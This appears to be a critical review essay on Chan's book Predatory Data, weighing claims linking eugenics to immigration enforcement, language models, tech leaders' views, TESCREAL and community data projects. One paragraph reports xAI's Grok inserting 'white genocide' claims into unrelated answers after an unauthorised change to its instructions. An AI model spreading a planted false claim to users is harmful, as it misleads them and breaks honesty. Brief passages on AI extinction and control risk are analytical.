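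Chan then infers that the administration's strategy "builds from this 19th-century movement's playbook". The word "playbook" suggests deliberate copying, but that claim is unsupported because she names no official, contract or memo in her essay that drew on eugenic methods.

It works better as a comparison. Users of CBP Home are asked to put themselves on record to show that they are the good kind of immigrant, as Chinese women were under the Page Act. But unlike those women, who were trying to enter the country, the app's users agree to leave. The official priorities for removal also concern crimes and visas, which are not inherited.

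Those priorities may not match what happens in practice. Jessica Pishko, a journalist writing in the same issue of the magazine, cites a finding by the libertarian Cato Institute that 65 percent of people ICE had arrested since October 2024 had no criminal record. This is good evidence that the line between "good immigrants" and "real criminals" is unreliable, but not that ICE selects people for their supposed heredity. President Trump's remarks about "bad genes" suggest a shared belief at the top of government, but someone would still have to show that the remarks affected whom the software puts first.

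Pishko's article contains a stronger case for descent from eugenics than Chan's does. In the late 1970s John Tanton, an eye doctor and self-taught eugenicist, started the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR). A FAIR lawyer was the main drafter of the 1996 immigration law, which made many more people deportable and lets local police act as immigration agents. Two of Trump's chief immigration advisers, Stephen Miller and Tom Homan, have links to the group.

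The connection to eugenics also goes back further than Pishko traces it. In the 1980s and 1990s, FAIR received more than a million dollars from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president was Harry Laughlin, the eugenicist who had advised Congress in the 1920s. People, money and a statute therefore connect the eugenics movement to the rules that ICE now enforces. This supports the claim that immigration policy descends from eugenics, but it does not show that the data system does, since a government with no eugenic history could buy Palantir's software and use it to deport people.

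### Probable worlds and language models

Chan's broadest argument is that AI systems based on prediction, including large language models, favour "probable worlds" over minority ways of living and thinking. This would apply even to software that isn't used to punish anyone.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, chooses one and repeats the process. Suppose 90 percent of the writers in its training text answer a question one way and 10 percent another. A model that kept to those proportions would give the minority answer to 100 of every 1,000 users, while one that always chose the more likely answer would never give it. Developers then train models further on people's ratings of their answers, which can narrow the range again or push it towards views that were never the most common. Chan's concern therefore has a sound technical basis, but how far models favour common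 answers has to be measured.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers mostly described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The models came from different developers, so even switching to another company's model would have given a user little variety.

For *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics. Nearly all gave a narrower range of factual claims than a basic web search, though newer models did better than older ones. On topics about particular countries, the claims reflected English-language Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language, which is close to what Chan describes.

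Political opinions fit her account less well. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. About half of American voters would not share that view, so "majoritarian" is the wrong word. The models may reflect the people who write, rate and publish the most, who can be dominant without being a majority. Asking the models to be neutral also made their answers seem less slanted, so the perceived slant depends partly on the user's request. All three studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the size of these effects may have changed.

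In some fields, models that work by prediction can go beyond common answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A model could not have found this construction by repeating what most mathematicians had written.

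Developers can reward a model for an unusual proof because a computer can check whether it is correct, but no such check exists for unusual views about how to raise children or care for the dead. A model could therefore be highly original in mathematics and still give everyone the same advice about a funeral.

Chan calls these "the majoritarian, probable world terms of techno-eugenicists", but the comparison with eugenics is awkward. Galton admired eminent people, who were statistically rare, more than average ones. He wanted more of them, and his followers worried that the ordinary majority would outbreed them. A model that gives everyone the most common answer has almost the opposite fault. It may share with eugenics a tendency to treat some minorities as errors in the data, but that resemblance is loose. The harm Chan describes, a gradual loss of other ways of thinking, would matter just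 as much without any connection to eugenics.

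## Technology leaders' beliefs and related scholarship

Chan's evidence for shared belief comes mainly from technology leaders' public statements. In her chapter on techno-eugenics, *Of Merit, Metrics, and Myth*, Chan (2025) connects their outlook to the idea of a "cognitive elite". Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray popularized the phrase in *The Bell Curve* (1994), which argued that American society increasingly sorts people by intelligence and that much of the difference in intelligence is inherited.

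According to Belyaev, Chan describes a technology elite that despises "the weak" and thinks its superior intellect gives it a moral right to shape the future. She compares this elite with eugenicists on education, regulation and decline. Eugenicists argued that schooling and public support were useless for people whose test scores supposedly proved them inferior. They also warned of "race suicide", by which they meant that groups they considered superior were having too few children.

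In a published excerpt, Chan writes that a new generation of "techno-eugenic promoters" describes technological decline in dark terms, while others continue the industry's usual hype. She thinks both help dominant classes keep their power. She also calls "inflated cries of existential crisis" an old way of justifying authoritarian rule. She pairs those cries with "xenophobic paranoia", so she seems to mean claims that a society or its majority is under threat. The passage doesn't address whether AI could cause human extinction.

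### What Thiel, Musk and Andreessen have said

According to Belyaev, who cites page 192 of the book, Chan points out that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded Palantir, has repeatedly questioned the value of mass higher education. Since 2011 his foundation has paid a small number of young people, at first $100,000 each, to skip or leave college. In a TechCrunch interview that year, he compared higher education to a housing bubble, overpriced and paid for with debt. He also asked why Harvard, if it was so good, didn't open a hundred branches so that more people could attend.

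Publishers Weekly says that Chan links this kind of rhetoric to the eugenicists' case against public education. But the reasons are nearly opposite, since eugenicists thought education was wasted on the least able, while Thiel thinks college often wastes the time of the most able. His argument about prices and debt doesn't depend on any theory of heredity. In *The Anti-Intellectualism of Silicon Valley Elites*, a hostile commentary, Spiers attributes Thiel's campaign to technology oligarchs' conviction that they have nothing left to learn, an arrogance that would explain it without eugenics.

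Thiel's 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, "The Education of a Libertarian", fits Chan's argument better. He wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and complained that the growth of welfare and votes for women had made life hard for libertarians. He later added that he did not want to take anyone's vote away. Galton would have sympathised with this distrust of the mass of voters, but Thiel did not say that those voters were biologically inferior.

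Peter Thiel's talk of decline is mostly about inventions. In "The End of the Future" (2011), he argued that progress outside computing had slowed since about 1970. That fits Chan's phrase "technological decline" well, though Thiel wants more technology as the remedy.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with a New York Times interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel if he wanted the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, then said yes, and added that he also wanted radical changes to human beings. His hesitation is striking, but it is weak evidence of whom he would want to survive.

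The evidence on Elon Musk is stronger. Belyaev reports that Chan accuses him of supporting "replacement" theories, which hold that elites are using immigration to displace white people, and of spreading memes about "white genocide" in 2023. That July, Musk reacted to a video of a politician leading the chant "Kill the Boer" by posting that people were openly pushing for the genocide of white people in South Africa. In November, a user accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people and supporting immigration by minorities, and Musk replied that the user had told "the actual truth". Two weeks later he apologised and said the reply might be the worst post he had ever written. The fear that other groups will overwhelm white people is close to Madison Grant's, but Grant also ranked races by ancestry, which Musk does not do in these two posts.

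An article on Chan's book, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, goes further and says that Musk and Thiel have "overtly promoted fraudulent race science". This charge is the article's, not Chan's. One of its examples is Musk's reply to a now-deleted post suggesting that students at historically Black institutions have lower IQs. Musk wrote that a plane would have to crash and kill hundreds of people before anyone changed diversity policies. He neither endorsed nor objected to the IQ claim in that reply, but he brought it to a very large audience.

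Musk comes closest to historical eugenics when he talks about children. In *Why Silicon Valley is bringing eugenics back*, Marx (2023) quotes him from a 2015 biography: "if each successive generation of smart people has fewer kids, that's probably bad." Galton had the same worry. Musk added in the same passage that he was not saying only smart people should have children, and Marx acknowledges that Musk does not ask anyone else to have fewer. Eugenicists called encouraging births among the supposedly superior "positive eugenics". Musk's remark belongs to that tradition, but it includes no call for sterilization or exclusion.

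Belyaev also says that Chan quotes a Silicon Valley ideologue, whom he does not name, as saying that technology drives progress and regulation leads to catastrophe. This is probably the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that slowing AI will cause preventable deaths, which he calls a form of murder. He also writes that technology does not care about anyone's race or national origin, and that the Earth could support 50 billion people. Belyaev compares the quoted statement to social Darwinism, the view that the strongest should dominate without interference. The comparison may be fair, but eugenicists depended on regulation, including sterilization laws, immigration quotas and inspectors to enforce them.

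Chan might have found a better example in reproductive technology. Mother Jones (2026) describes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years trying to work out how to stop AI from destroying humanity. He did this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Thiel helped to fund. He concluded that no one alive is smart enough to solve the problem, and he now promotes genetic methods of having more intelligent children. Thiel's investment firm has also backed Nucleus Genomics, which lets prospective parents compare embryos on traits including predicted intelligence.

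Ranking embryos by inherited ability helps to decide who is born, which makes it much closer to Galton's programme than COMPAS is. The important difference from Galton's programme is that parents choose and no official forces them. Some philosophers defend the practice as "liberal eugenics", so even a few supporters accept the word "eugenics".

### From a belief to a product

Repeated statements over many years are decent evidence of what someone believes, but customers, engineers, laws and old records also shape what a company sells. Chan observed in a piece published by Political Research Associates that Palantir received $113 million from the federal government in the first four months of Trump's second term. This gives Thiel a financial interest in deportation. But ICE decides whom to remove first. Showing that Thiel's opinions affected that choice would require an instruction from him,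 a design document or a change in the software that followed his intervention.

Technology can also cause harm without anyone holding prejudiced beliefs, and founders' speeches alone would not reveal that harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software whose scores American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and less money had gone into treating Black patients.

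Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, may be the closest thing to a documented case of a technology leader's opinion reaching users through a product. In May 2025 it began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted, to its answers on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and did not say who had made it. Grok spread the claim but did not score users or refuse them anything. To test a system that does sort people, researchers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race or nationality, and compare the results before and after an executive intervened.

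### TESCREAL and its critics

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres have a separate theory about eugenics in the technology industry. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and cosmists imagine new kinds of minds spreading through space, and singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Rationalism here refers to a community devoted to better reasoning that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

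In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental task, come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes are still widespread in the AGI movement, and that its members use the language of safety to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety procedures can be written.

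This theory concerns why people want AGI, while Chan's concerns how institutions collect and use data. Its evidence of descent from eugenics is better than Chan's in one respect, because a named person connects transhumanism to the eugenics movement. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The connection is much weaker for effective altruism, which grew largely out of arguments about charity and global poverty.

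Chan, Gebru and Torres spoke together on April 10, 2025, at the event recorded in Data & Society's *Resisting Predatory Data* (2025). Gebru complained that people now ask what "the super-intelligent thing" will do, when they should ask what its builders are doing as they amass power, damage the environment and steal data. Torres called techno-eugenics an existential threat, more likely than an asteroid hitting the Earth. In her quoted remark, Chan urged people to be brave and "build other forms of solidarity", without mentioning superintelligence. The other two speakers' views are not evidence of hers.

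Gebru has a point about language, since "the AI decided" can hide a decision that a company made. But people can worry about a powerful system without ignoring its makers. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI research indefinitely, which would constrain the companies more than what most of their critics propose. Torres's comparison also sets a low bar, because the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the chance of an asteroid or comet destroying humanity's future in the next century at about one in a million.

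In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan objects that the label groups together people who disagree about almost everything important. Yudkowsky thinks that AI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI would kill people it could have saved. Brennan accepts that they share some assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Republicans and Democrats likewise both believe in elections, which is useful to know but doesn't help predict how either party will vote on a bill. Brennan's article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, so it is partly an insider's defence. The objection still seems logically right to me, because people who share a premise need not share a programme.

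Torres (2025) has since extended the accusation in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, claiming that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hide a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about AI safety. Even if that is true, their motives don't affect how dangerous a superhuman AI would be or how hard it would be to control. Brennan makes the related point that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, such as how likely AI is to cause extinction within decades.

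Torres's list of Yudkowsky's failed forecasts is more relevant. Yudkowsky once predicted that computers would surpass humanity in 2021 and that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. These failures are a reason to distrust his dates, but they do not rebut other researchers' evidence. The history of eugenics matters more for the question of whose idea of "intelligence" or "improvement" an AI company adopts.

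### Is it the first book to draw this line?

Earlier work makes it hard to accept the University of California Press's claim that *Predatory Data* is the first book to draw a direct line from eugenicists' data techniques to big data. Wendy Chun's *Discriminating Data* (2021) has a chapter called "Correlating Eugenics", which connects the statistics of Galton and his successor Karl Pearson to present-day prediction. Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022) discusses eugenics in the history of statistics and intelligence research, and Malcolm Harris's *Palo Alto* (2023) covers the eugenicists of early Stanford. Both books are on the reading list for the April 2025 event on Data & Society's page. Ongweso's essay on Silicon Valley, *Eugenics, Environmental Ruin, and Surveillance* (2023), also connected eugenics and surveillance. Chan did not discover the line from eugenicists' data techniques to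 big data, though she may be the first to give it a whole book.

Research on race and technology was already a large field. The Social Science Research Council's *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US* reviews work on border control and criminal justice, the areas from which Chan draws much of her modern evidence. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) showed that a Google search for "black girls" had returned pornography on its first page. Noble blamed the search business's dependence on advertising, as well as older racist and sexist images of Black women. In *Race After Technology* (2019), Ruha Benjamin coined "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce old inequalities but are promoted as more objective than the systems they replace.

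Chan adds a longer history of immigration control to this work and makes eugenics her main theme, whereas Benjamin's phrase refers to racial segregation. Her history does not replace Noble's kind of evidence, because anyone could repeat Noble's search and see the result, while a claim about eugenic ancestry can't be checked that way.

Georgia van Toorn and Karen Soldatic wrote about eugenics before Chan's book appeared. Their 2024 article, "Disablism, racism and the spectre of eugenics in digital welfare", brings together disability, race and the automation of public support. Welfare is a promising subject for such research because eugenicists wanted to control who received support. Chan mostly adds breadth, also covering borders, city planning and the beliefs of technology leaders.

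### Data pluralism in Argentina and Illinois

Chan's alternative is data pluralism, which she presents in *The Coalitional Lives of Data Pluralism* (2025) as the work of feminist coalitions across generations. Her excerpt describes projects that answer local needs, use many methods and take time to build relationships.

Chan's example from Argentina is a register of femicides, killings of women because they are women. Belyaev, citing pages 152 and 153, says that activists painstakingly added victims whom official reports had left out. They cared about justice and memory, and deliberately did not try to gather as much data as possible. He calls the project the National Register of Femicide, which is confusing because Argentina's Supreme Court has published an official register with nearly the same name since 2015.

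Activists at La Casa del Encuentro, a women's organisation, had started earlier and had been counting cases from press reports since 2008. They found 277 femicides in 2014, while the court's register, which relies on judicial files, has 225 for that year. Without the activists' list, nobody could have asked about the difference. The two counts use different sources, and someone has to judge the motive in each case, so the difference doesn't prove that the court missed 52 murders.

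The work is slow and distressing, because volunteers read about killings day after day. In *Counting Feminicide* (2024), Catherine D'Ignazio describes how researchers and activists built software that finds news articles likely to report such a killing and sends them to the people who keep the lists. This predictive system serves the activists because they asked for it, know what it is for and make the final decision about every case.

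Chan's Community Data Clinic works with local organisations in Illinois. New Books Network gives no results for the Champaign projects in the book, but a hypothetical case illustrates the principle. If a city wanted to know why families in one neighbourhood miss medical appointments, a predictive system might give each family a risk score. Under data pluralism, residents would help choose the questions, and might ask about bus times and clinic hours before anyone asked about the families. They would also decide what the city could publish or keep.

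### Correcting a system, refusing it, or counting everyone

Data justice researchers share many of these concerns. Linnet Taylor's "What is data justice?" (2017) proposes that people should have a say in how others see them through data, freedom over which technologies they use, and protection from discrimination. The first principle covers both being counted and being able to stay out of the records. This helps with a difficulty in Chan's argument, because a murdered woman's family may want her in a database while an undocumented immigrant has good reason to avoid one. Chan's history helps explain why the immigrant would be afraid, but Taylor explains more clearly what the family and the immigrant are each owed.

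Technical fairness research usually starts with an existing system and tries to correct it. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the racial gap they had found would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Abolishing the software would not have created more places in the programme, and doctors choosing without it might not have chosen more fairly. Correcting the software was clearly worthwhile, though it would not address an objection to the task itself.

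Some technical researchers recognise this. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned against the "solutionism trap", the failure to notice that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology. So Chan and the engineers partly agree, although she asks much more often whether a system should exist.

Small projects, which Chan prefers, can miss changes in the rate of rare events such as femicide. The Argentine figures show 277 femicides among about 21.7 million women and girls. At that rate, a district with 50,000 women would expect roughly two deaths every three years. If the rate there doubled, the chance of a year with no deaths would still be more than one in four, so a local group could document each case carefully and never detect the change. The activists' count, Chan's best example of community data, was useful to national politics because it covered the whole country.

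Local projects also use different definitions, which makes their figures hard to combine, and many depend on a few volunteers or temporary grants. Places with no organised group may have no data. A national office can require every hospital or court to report in the same way and check for people it has missed. The US Census Bureau's own follow-up survey found that its 2020 count had missed about 5 percent of Hispanic residents, an error that affects political representation and public money and that no neighbourhood project could have measured.

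Chan's suspicion of national data has a historical basis. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army detailed local counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it plan their removal to camps.
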